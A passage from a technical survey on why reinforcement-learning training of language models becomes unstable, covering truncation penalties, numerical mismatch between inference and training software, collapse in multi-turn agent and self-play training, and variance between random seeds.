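If truncated answers carry no penalty, nothing discourages the policy from running over the length limit. DAPO therefore adds a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Adding this penalty to the earlier changes raised the score from 38 to 41.

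Khatri and colleagues instead interrupt the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and insert an instruction to give the final answer. Replacing the interruption with a length penalty did not improve their final recipe.

Truncation is also a warning sign. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with 768 answers per update, truncation rates of 10% to 15% destabilised training, and performance didn't recover without intervention. In their stable runs, fewer than 5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were truncated for over 90% of training, and the rate for the larger Llama-4 Scout always stayed below 2%. With a limit of about 34,000 tokens, the share of truncated answers briefly reached 4% and then fell below 2%.

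The loss of complete answers, which they blame for the instability, probably doesn't fully explain it, because losing 15% of 768 answers leaves about 650, and their final recipe trained well with only 512. Truncation also changes what the policy learns from, since long answers tend to come from hard problems. The instability could also cause the truncation, since a policy that is already drifting into random or repetitive text will often fail to stop. None of their experiments varied the truncation rate alone, so the results can't separate these possibilities.

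It can be hard for a model to recover from a collapse during training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with Clip-Cov, a modified clipping rule meant to preserve entropy. The model's MATH-500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Over the same period, its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in a box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every answer then failed, most groups of answers contained no differences in reward, which left almost no signal to steer the policy back towards finishing its answers.

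## Numerical differences between sampling and training software

RL systems for language models usually run the policy in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts, and a training framework such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Developers use a separate inference engine for speed, because generating rollouts can take about 70% of the training time (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*).

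The sampling and training programs load the same weights, but they give the same token slightly different probabilities, and occasionally very different ones. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch. An earlier post by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reports tokens with a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other. Each run uses both programs, so this mismatch can affect every update.

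### Where the differences come from

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the results of arithmetic. In bfloat16 (BF16), the usual format for language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003 in that order. The first sum, 1.003, rounds to 1, and so does the second, so the total is 1. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. Programs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

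The two programs add numbers in different orders because the inference engine produces tokens one after another, while the training software processes a finished answer in parallel. They may also divide the model among processors differently. Yao and colleagues found that the largest gap within an answer grew with the answer's length and with the difference in how the programs divided the model.

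Even a single program can give different results for the same text. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that a change in batch size can make the software split a calculation into different blocks, which changes the order of addition. A token's probability can therefore depend on how many other prompts the engine is processing at the same time. In one answer from Qwen3-8B, the inference engine's most likely word after "The problem states" was "that", while the training software gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

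Mixture-of-experts models have another source of error. At each expert layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300, a tiny numerical error can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert's weights, which changes the input to every later layer.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured these errors in a mixture-of-experts model and in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The dense model's errors were small and bounded, as expected from rounding. Most errors in the mixture-of-experts model were also small, but a few were far larger. These extreme errors grew as the two programs chose different experts at more layers.

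### How small errors add up

Write $\pi$ for the policy as the training software computes it and $\mu$ for the same policy in the inference engine. The mismatch ratio of a token is

$$k_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

and multiplying these ratios gives the ratio for the whole answer. Suppose the training software's log-probability is 0.001 higher for each of 10,000 tokens. The errors add up to 10, so the answer's ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they largely cancel. Their sum is then typically about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, which changes the ratio by only about 10%. The average size of the errors therefore says little about a long answer unless we also know whether they tend to have the same sign.

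A few large errors can matter more than thousands of small ones. During the training of *LongCat-Next* (2026), a multimodal model, collapse often began with one or a few tokens in an answer. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine but 0.01 in the training software, while the probabilities of the other tokens differed by about 0.001. This token changes the answer's log-ratio by about 3.7, as much as 3,700 tokens with log-probability errors of 0.001 in the same direction. Averaged over an answer of 1,000 tokens, it contributes less than 0.004, which is easy to miss.

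The same numerical disturbance also has a larger effect on the ratio of an unlikely token. Yu and colleagues show that

$$k_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability in the training software and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. With $\varepsilon_t = 1$, the ratio is 2.55 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. In their measurements, the spread of $\varepsilon_t$ was similar for likely and unlikely tokens.

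### Off-policy training by accident

The policy gradient assumes that the policy being trained wrote the answers. With two programs, the system instead computes

$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The sampling software generates answers from $\mu$, but the training software computes the gradient using $\pi$. Training is therefore off-policy even if the developers use each batch for only one update.

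PPO's importance ratio doesn't fix this mismatch. Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the training software, so the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update and doesn't reflect the mismatch. Others use the probabilities that the inference engine recorded. If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the training software gives it 0.01, the ratio starts at 0.025, far outside the usual clipping range, before any weight has changed.

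*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests whether the mismatch can cause collapse. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match those of the training software bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM. The experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which ruled out old rollouts as a cause. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Training a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

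They then trained the dense model with GRPO, which makes several updates per batch. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM's recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely.

Recording the right probabilities wasn't enough, because the optimiser still changed the policy as computed by the training software, and those changes did not always carry over to the inference engine. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

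These comparisons are strong evidence that mismatch can cause collapse, since they remove the mismatch without changing the loss, data or learning rate. A common warning sign, the estimated KL divergence between the old and updated policies, couldn't detect the mismatch because it left out the inference engine's probabilities. In the run with recomputed probabilities, this estimate stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

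### More precise arithmetic

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the mismatch by switching both programs from BF16 to FP16, an older 16-bit format. BF16 uses 8 bits for a number's range and 7 for its precision, while FP16 uses 5 and 10, so the gap between 1 and the next larger number it can represent is 0.00098 instead of 0.0078. In a test on competition problems, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

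FP16 is more precise than BF16 but covers a smaller range. The largest number it can store is about 66,000, and very small gradients round to zero. Training software can prevent this rounding by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by the same factor before the update. BF16 became standard largely because it avoids the need for this scaling in pretraining, where numbers vary more widely.

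Qi and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16 on 1,460 solvable problems. With BF16, GRPO collapsed after reaching 73% training accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another. With FP16, training was stable, accuracy approached 100%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. FP16 also stabilised a LoRA run that had collapsed after about 600 steps with BF16, and it improved training on larger dense and mixture-of-experts models.

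In another experiment, they kept BF16 in the training software and raised only the inference engine to 32-bit precision (FP32). Training became fully stable, although the software computed gradients the same way as before. This makes it unlikely that FP16 helped only by producing more accurate gradients. However, FP32 inference was nearly three times slower, so the researchers consider it impractical for large runs.

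An option that takes less compute is to use FP32 only in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores. Khatri and colleagues made this change in both programs, and the fitted ceiling on accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.61 in their early recipe, well above their margin of error of 0.02. When they removed the change from their final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but the mixture-of-experts model Llama-4 Scout did worse.

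The early recipe used DAPO's clipping, while the final one used CISPO's capped weights. Khatri and colleagues say that extra precision in the last layer helps most with losses like DAPO's. Its value therefore depends on the algorithm and the model, and testing it in only one recipe can make it seem essential or unnecessary. The extra precision also doesn't remove errors from earlier layers. When Yao and colleagues raised the precision of vLLM's last layer and made it return its actual sampling probabilities, the gap between sampling and training probabilities shrank but did not close.

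### Correcting the updates instead

Developers can also leave the mismatch in place and correct for it. Multiplying each token's update by $k_t$ would correct for the difference in that token's probability, but a few enormous ratios can then dominate the batch. In Yu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model, the theoretical limit on the gradient's error was more than 20 times as high with this exact correction as the corresponding figure with no correction. The method that Yao and colleagues proposed, truncated importance sampling, caps the ratio:

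$$w_t = \min(k_t,\ C).$$

With a cap of 2, a token with a ratio of 1.3 gets a weight of 1.3, and one with a ratio of 50 gets a weight of 2. The cap reintroduces some bias but reduces noise. The method improved training on a 32-billion-parameter model, where some probabilities differed by as much as 1. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with smaller differences, it did not always help but did no harm.

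The correction can make even a larger mismatch acceptable. Yao and colleagues stored the inference engine's weights as 8-bit numbers, which sped up generation but made the probabilities less accurate. Performance suffered without a correction. With truncation, the 32-billion-parameter model did as well with 8-bit rollouts as with BF16 rollouts, and better than with uncorrected BF16 rollouts.

Truncation only delayed collapse in *P1-VL* (2026), a project on physics olympiad problems that trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Training became stable only when the team discarded whole answers with excessive ratios, a method called sequence-level masking. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite result with Qwen3-4B-Base, where truncation worked but masking individual tokens did not.

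| Experiment | Capping token ratios | Masking | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 1.5B dense model | Collapsed after reaching 82% or 88% accuracy, depending on the framework | Whole answers: stable but slow, 95% accuracy | Stable, about 99% accuracy |
| *P1-VL*, 30B mixture-of-experts model | Collapsed later | Whole answers: stable | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 4B dense model | Stable | Single tokens: collapsed | Collapsed |

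One reason to discard whole answers is that a token's ratio corrects only the choice of that token. Later tokens still follow text that the training software's version of the policy might almost never have produced. Tian and colleagues traced collapse when training on old rollouts to such later tokens. The unlikely tokens themselves did less harm because their updates were already small. The *LongCat-Next* team also blames errors that spread from a bad token to the rest of the answer. But the effect on later tokens can't be the whole explanation, since truncating token ratios was enough in Zhang and colleagues' run.

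Yu and colleagues propose a cap that depends on the token's probability:

$$w_t = \min\left(k_t,\ 1+\lambda(1-p_t)\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the cap is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.01 for one with probability 0.99, so it treats equal numerical disturbances alike. It gave the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models tested. But for nearly certain tokens, the cap was so close to 1 that ordinary rounding errors triggered it, and average accuracy fell from 34.8 to 29.0 until the researchers set a minimum width.

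### Is the mismatch a cause or a symptom?

Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before every collapse they observed. We might expect fixed differences between the two programs alone to produce a mismatch of about the same size throughout a run, so something about training must move the policy towards weights for which the programs' outputs differ more.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is an optimisation problem. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 300 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while the mismatch and the gradients grew. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small. They suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects, though they did not measure the shape of those regions.

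They then designed a schedule that starts at the higher rate and halves it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. The interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before answers lengthen sharply. This happened around step 100, when answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept the 4-billion-parameter model stable, but an interval of 250 only delayed its collapse. An 8-billion-parameter model did best with 160 steps, and its AIME accuracy declined with 204. The schedule can prevent collapse, but the interval must be chosen with some care, and the factor of 1.8 comes from only two models.

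A lower learning rate might only delay the collapse, as it did in some of Song and colleagues' runs with old rollouts. If so, a tenth of the rate would move a collapse from step 300 to about step 3,000. The schedule is a better test because it starts at the full rate. With an interval of 204 steps, its learning rates add up to as much by about step 400 as the original run's did by step 300, so delay alone can't explain stability well beyond step 400.

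The learning rate schedule doesn't show whether the mismatch caused the original collapse, because a lower learning rate reduces the mismatch but also weakens every other harmful update, including those from noisy gradients. Training collapsed under FP16, so finer rounding wasn't enough to prevent it in this setup. But some mismatch remains with FP16, and it may have grown large enough to destabilize training.

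Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, attribute the growing mismatch to misassigned credit. They argue that consistently giving some tokens too much or too little weight changes what the optimiser maximises. Over many updates, the policy moves towards this altered goal, which can make the sampling and training programs disagree more. The larger mismatch then distorts the token weights further.

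They tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters that was stable under GSPO, which clips whole answers. When they multiplied the weight of tokens with probabilities below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3, the mismatch began to grow, and it grew faster with larger multipliers. Reducing the weight of these tokens also made the mismatch grow, but random changes that averaged out to zero did not.

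Because Dong and colleagues deliberately changed the weights, this experiment shows that consistent errors in credit can make the mismatch grow, but not that such errors explain the growth in ordinary runs. It also doesn't establish that the growing mismatch lowered the model's accuracy, because training towards the wrong goal could have done that directly. Their test of truncation, which corrects the weights without changing either program's arithmetic, is closer to normal practice. Truncation slowed the growth of the mismatch but did not stop it.

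The mismatch, measured as the standard deviation of the token ratios, grew by 88% in the mixture-of-experts model and by 2% in a dense model over the same number of steps. The dense model had 7 billion parameters and trained on different problems, so expert routing may not explain the entire difference.

Studies disagree somewhat about the role of noise. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) reports that a baseline designed to reduce gradient noise kept the mismatch small and extended stable training, which supports Zhang and colleagues' account. But Dong and colleagues' random changes added noise without making the mismatch grow. The two results are compatible if the added noise was too weak to affect the mismatch, or if the new baseline helped for another reason.

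The evidence fits a feedback loop: mismatch distorts the updates, and the distorted updates increase the mismatch. Making the programs agree, correcting the weights or taking smaller steps could each interrupt it. A useful test would repeat Zhang and colleagues' run at its original learning rate with an inference engine that matches the training software exactly. If the model still collapsed around step 300, the mismatch would be a symptom of the instability in that run, not its cause. If the model remained stable, the schedule probably worked by keeping the mismatch small.

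### What deterministic training can and can't do

Fixing the seed makes the software draw the same random numbers, but rounding errors can still change which tokens it chooses. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.6 and "but" with probability 0.4, and the software chooses "so" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If adding numbers in a different order moves this boundary to 0.60001, a random number between 0.6 and 0.60001 now gives "so" instead of "but". With a shift of that size at every token, about 10% of 10,000-token answers would contain at least one changed token, so a batch of 500 answers would almost certainly include some changed answers. The next update would then differ, and the runs would diverge, as they did in the Breakout experiment when only the arithmetic varied.

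Deterministic training removes this source of variation by fixing the order of every calculation. The software has to add the processors' results in a set order rather than as they arrive, and split each calculation the same way for every batch size. In asynchronous training, developers also need to fix which version of the policy writes each part of an answer. These rules slow the software because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. VeXact recovers some of the lost speed through other optimisations, but its developers still describe a trade-off between performance and numerical stability.

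A deterministic inference engine produces the same results every time, but those results can still differ from the training software's. VeXact is deterministic and also removes this mismatch by using the same model code and basic calculations as the training software.

Even perfect numerical agreement between the sampling and training software doesn't make different seeds produce the same result. If one seed draws 0.55 and another draws 0.65, the first run samples "so" and the second samples "but". Exact arithmetic only ensures that each run makes the same choice when repeated with the same seed. Determinism is still useful for debugging, since a developer can rerun a failed seed and reproduce the failure. But if the failure disappears after a code change, the developer needs to try other seeds, because even a trivial change can alter an early token and, with it, the rest of the run.

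## Games and multi-step tasks

In a game or a task that uses tools, the model writes a message, the environment replies, and the reply becomes part of the prompt for the next message. The environment might be an opponent, a search engine or an online shop. Researchers call each exchange a turn and the sequence of turns a trajectory.

### One score for many decisions

Most multi-turn training uses the same algorithms as single-answer training. The probability of a trajectory depends on both the model and the environment, but only the model's part depends on the weights. If $a_n$ is the model's message at turn $n$, $s_n$ is everything before it, and $R(\tau)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$, the policy gradient is

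$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R(\tau)\sum_n \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)\right].$$

The training software leaves the environment's text out of the update, although the model still reads it. GRPO compares several trajectories that start from the same situation and gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, whichever turn it belongs to.

This makes it hard to work out which decisions caused the result, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose a task succeeds only if every decision is right, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes 59% of five-turn tasks but only 12% of 20-turn tasks. In a failed 20-turn attempt, about 18 of the 20 decisions were right, yet GRPO penalises all 20 equally. Over many trajectories the right decisions are reinforced overall, because they also appear in every success, but a single update is a poor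 guide to which decisions were right.

Multi-turn tasks bring back several classical causes of instability. Rewards become rare again as tasks get longer. The environment can also amplify small differences. For example, in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. As in Atari games, the policy also determines which situations it learns from. If developers add a critic to divide the credit between turns, the targets the critic is trained to predict change during training.

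### Collapse into fixed patterns

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: Bandit, a single choice between two gambles; Sokoban; Frozen Lake, where the player sometimes slips in a random direction; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In Bandit and Sokoban, both PPO and GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, though PPO lasted longer and scored higher. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, probably because random slips make it hard for PPO's critic to predict the result. Both methods succeeded on WebShop, where the model already earned high rewards before training.

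Early in the Bandit runs, the models reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later they repeated the same phrases whatever the question. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap and present it as a problem of multi-turn training. Multiple turns can't be the whole explanation, because Bandit has only one. The small models (0.5 billion parameters for the three simpler tasks) and small batches (eight prompts each) may also have contributed.

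A drop in the spread of rewards was sometimes an early warning of collapse. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point about 50 steps before the reward peaked. On Sokoban, however, the spread and the average reward fell together near step 10. A low spread doesn't always indicate a problem, since a policy that solves every problem also earns equal rewards. Spikes in the gradient came later, and recovery was unlikely after them.

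Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards helped. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of prompts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. Wang and colleagues keep 25% by default, which leaves two of the eight prompts in a batch, but warn that this may be too strict for other tasks. Models also learned faster and did better on other tasks when trained on fresh rollouts, with each batch used for one update instead of five or ten.

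Multi-turn tasks add settings that single-answer training doesn't have, such as the maximum number of actions per turn. With a limit of one, the model solved 12% of Sokoban levels. It solved 34% with a limit of six but only 22% with seven. The test used 256 levels, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop, but variation between training seeds might.

Reasoning also got shorter during training. On Sokoban, it fell from an average of 307 tokens per response to 90 after 200 steps. A model trained without reasoning solved about as many levels as one trained with it (20.7%, compared with 21.5%). The reward depended mainly on the result, so it did little to preserve reasoning that did not help the model win. Some trajectories earned high rewards even though their reasoning contradicted the state of the game.

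*RAGEN-2* (2026) proposes a measure of whether reasoning still depends on the prompt. If $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ is the reasoning, their mutual information is

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the variation in reasoning across all prompts and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variation for a given prompt. A model that chooses at random from the same stock phrases for every prompt can have high entropy, but its mutual information is zero. High entropy therefore doesn't rule out this kind of collapse.

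Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so the method estimates it by computing how probable each piece of reasoning would be after every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning is specific, its own prompt should usually give it the highest probability. If the model has collapsed into templates, the method can identify the right prompt only by chance, or 1.6% of the time in a batch of 64. *RAGEN-2* links the collapse to low variation in rewards. When rewards vary little, they contribute little to the update, and regularisation terms such as a KL penalty dominate it. This would explain why selecting prompts with varied rewards helps.

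### When correct answers become less likely

Search agents can collapse in a different way. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With GRPO, the base and instruction-tuned versions of both sizes all collapsed within 300 steps.

The reward gave little warning of the collapse. In the run that Deng and colleagues describe in most detail, the reward rose from the start, but the probability of correct answers stayed flat. Between steps 60 and 120, this probability declined steadily while the reward kept rising and the gradients looked normal. After step 120, the probability fell sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward dropped. Deng and colleagues call the underlying problem lazy likelihood displacement, in which updates that should make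 correct answers more probable leave their probability unchanged or reduce it, along with that of incorrect answers.

They confirmed that GRPO's updates could directly lower the probability of correct answers. For each question in a set, they made one update from the same starting weights and measured the change in the probability of the correct answers. With weights from steps 120 to 140, this probability fell for more than half of the questions. Responses had not become longer and searches had not become more frequent, so neither explains the decline.

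Poor credit assignment partly explains the collapse. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect trajectories began with a search that found the same documents as a correct trajectory's search. Penalising the whole incorrect trajectory makes this useful search less likely. The search results also contribute because they are unlike the model's own writing, and the model gave its responses lower probabilities after more rounds of search. Entropy rose before the collapse, and the output turned into random tokens rather than the repeated phrases seen in the Echo Trap.

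The remedy adds a penalty when the policy becomes less likely to produce a message from a trajectory with a zero or positive advantage. For token $k$ of the message, the fall in log-probability is

$$\Delta_k = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid s_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid s_k).$$

If these changes add up to more than zero over the message, the loss increases in proportion to

$$\lambda\sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k).$$

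For example, if three tokens have changes of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.05, the total is positive and the sum in the penalty is 0.35, which counts only the positive changes. If the second change is −0.5 instead, the total is negative, which means the message has become more likely overall, so there is no penalty.

The strength of the penalty mattered. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model collapsed around step 200. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it collapsed around step 220, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ it remained stable. The stronger penalty also stabilised the other three models. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question sets:

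| Model | GRPO | GRPO with penalty | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.312 | 0.440 | 0.303 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.441 | 0.325 |
| 7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 | 0.431 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.483 | 0.385 |

The 0.440 score comes from a version with a weaker penalty on changes to the final answer, meant to encourage more searching. The standard penalty gave 0.360. Deng and colleagues report a relative gain of 45.2% for the 3B base model, but the gain calculated from their scores is 41%. The GRPO scores come from an earlier project's best checkpoints before collapse, so some of the improvement may be due to longer training.

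Preventing the fall in probability prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the fall matters. Numerical mismatch could still have contributed, because it has a larger effect on unlikely tokens, and the penalty stops useful tokens from becoming unlikely. Deng and colleagues object that mismatch doesn't explain why PPO is comparatively stable in these tasks. Despite this stability, PPO beat GRPO's best checkpoint on only one of the four models.

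### Bringing back the critic

A critic can help with credit assignment because it predicts the final reward after each turn. Suppose a shopping agent has a predicted success rate of 0.4. A good search raises it to 0.6, choosing the wrong product lowers it to 0.1, and buying that product earns a reward of 0. In the simplest calculation, each turn's advantage is the change in the prediction, which gives +0.2 for the search, −0.5 for the choice and −0.1 for the purchase. GRPO would give all three turns the same negative advantage.

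Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that PPO's usual prediction at every token makes the critic's task harder in multi-turn settings, because the text sometimes grows by one token and sometimes by a whole block from the environment. Their version makes one prediction per turn and gives the entire message a single advantage. They compared average rewards on WebShop and Sokoban:

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
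|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The critic mainly improved stability, although the runs lasted only 100 to 200 steps. Predicting by turn made a clear difference on Sokoban, but the gains on WebShop were so small that they could be due to chance.

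Li and colleagues tried to stop GRPO training from crashing on WebShop with reasoning enabled. Removing the division by the standard deviation didn't help, nor did removing the KL penalty. Using more questions with fewer attempts at each only delayed the crash. With Qwen3's long reasoning turned off, GRPO trained stably and reached a much higher reward than PPO did with reasoning. The crash therefore depended on how the model reasoned as well as on the algorithm.

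The critic also brings back classical tuning problems. Its learning rate had to be about 5 to 10 times the policy's, or training could stall or diverge. Li and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for the critic and 10⁻⁶ for the policy, and found that even slight changes to either rate could destabilize a run or make it fail. They don't give failure rates for different values, so it's hard to compare this sensitivity with that of PPO on simulated robots.

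Working by turn did make PPO less sensitive to another setting, the factor $\gamma$ by which it can discount later rewards at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten turns away keeps 90% of its value, but a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps only 0.004%. Token-level PPO therefore needed $\gamma = 1$, while turn-level PPO worked well at 0.99. Token-level PPO also needed a value of 1 for λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic, while turn-level PPO worked well at 0.9.

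### Winning as a reward

A win is unambiguous, but how well it reflects the quality of play depends on the opponent. Poor moves often win against a player who moves at random, while both good and bad moves usually lose against a much stronger player.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed opponents with self-play, where one model plays both sides. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified game with three cards) and a negotiation game. The winner earned 1 and the loser −1, and a draw gave both players 0.

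Training against random opponents collapsed. Playing against another language model, Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first, but progress then levelled off. The table shows why the two kinds of opponent provide different signals:

| Training step | Win rate against Gemini, when training against it | Win rate in self-play against a copy from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
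| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

At step 16, the model training against Gemini had no wins to learn from. In self-play, wins and losses remain balanced, so the results keep providing a training signal. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model learned to exploit a fixed opponent's weaknesses, although better play would also raise it. The plateau on other tests is stronger evidence for their view.

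A steady 50% win rate in self-play doesn't show improvement either, since two copies that had stopped learning would also win half their games. Qwen3-4B-Base's benchmark scores do show progress, with its average on eight reasoning benchmarks rising from 34.0% to 44.5% after self-play on all three games. Supervised training of the same base model on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average to 39.7%.

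Self-play adds its own instability because the opponent changes with every update. A move that wins now may lose against a later opponent, so the expected reward for the same position keeps changing, much like the targets in deep Q-learning.

The two sides may also have unequal chances of winning. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and the second wins 30%. Their average rewards are +0.4 and −0.4, even though the same model plays both. A single baseline averaged over both roles would be zero, so the first player's moves would tend to get positive advantages and the second player's negative ones, regardless of how well the model played.

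Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average, $b_{G,p}$, for each game $G$ and role $p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p},$$

where $R_p$ is the player's reward and $\alpha$ controls how slowly the average changes. In the example, a win as first player now earns an advantage of 0.6, while a win as second player earns 1.4.

This change had a large effect. Without separate baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, reasoning stayed around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. The timing of the collapse is unclear because the paper gives it as within 100 iterations in one passage and after 200 steps in another.

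### Many steps without an environment

A task can require many dependent steps without producing much variation between seeds. In *AdaC-GRPO*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, to solve Sudoku puzzles shown as pictures. One wrong digit makes the whole solution wrong, but the model writes a single answer and gets no response to its intermediate steps.

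One study trained each method with three seeds. Ordinary GRPO solved an average of 41.8% of the 768 test puzzles, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The study's own method, which chooses training puzzles that the model currently solves 30% to 80% of the time, averaged 58.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Three seeds could easily miss a rare failure, but these results show that training with long chains of reasoning doesn't have to vary widely between seeds.

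Part of this consistency came from puzzles that were too hard for GRPO to learn. GRPO solved only 3.9% of 9×9 puzzles in its main run, compared with 21.9% for the adaptive method. Before any RL, 99.7% of groups of eight answers sampled from the model for 9×9 puzzles contained no correct solution. At such low success rates, runs with different seeds can produce similar results because none of them receives a reward to learn from.

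Rewarding partly correct grids, a possible remedy for rare rewards, reduced the adaptive method's overall score from 58.6% to 23.7%, and the model solved none of the 9×9 puzzles. A grid can have many correct digits and still contain an early mistake that makes it impossible to complete, so the partial reward reinforced reasoning that led to such grids.

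## How much results differ between random seeds

When two runs of the same recipe score differently, part of the gap is evaluation noise and part is a real difference between the trained models. Only more training runs can show how large the second part is. If training runs differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ and repeated tests of one model differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$, the average score of $R$ runs, each tested $k$ times, has variance

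$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{k}\right).$$

Suppose $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 1 point and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ is 5 points. The score from one test of one run then has a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Averaging 64 tests of that run reduces it to 1.2 points, and spreading the 64 tests evenly over four training runs reduces it to 0.8.

### Noise in the test

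Many papers on mathematical reasoning report scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 percentage points each, or AMC 2023, which has 40 worth 2.5 each. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed.

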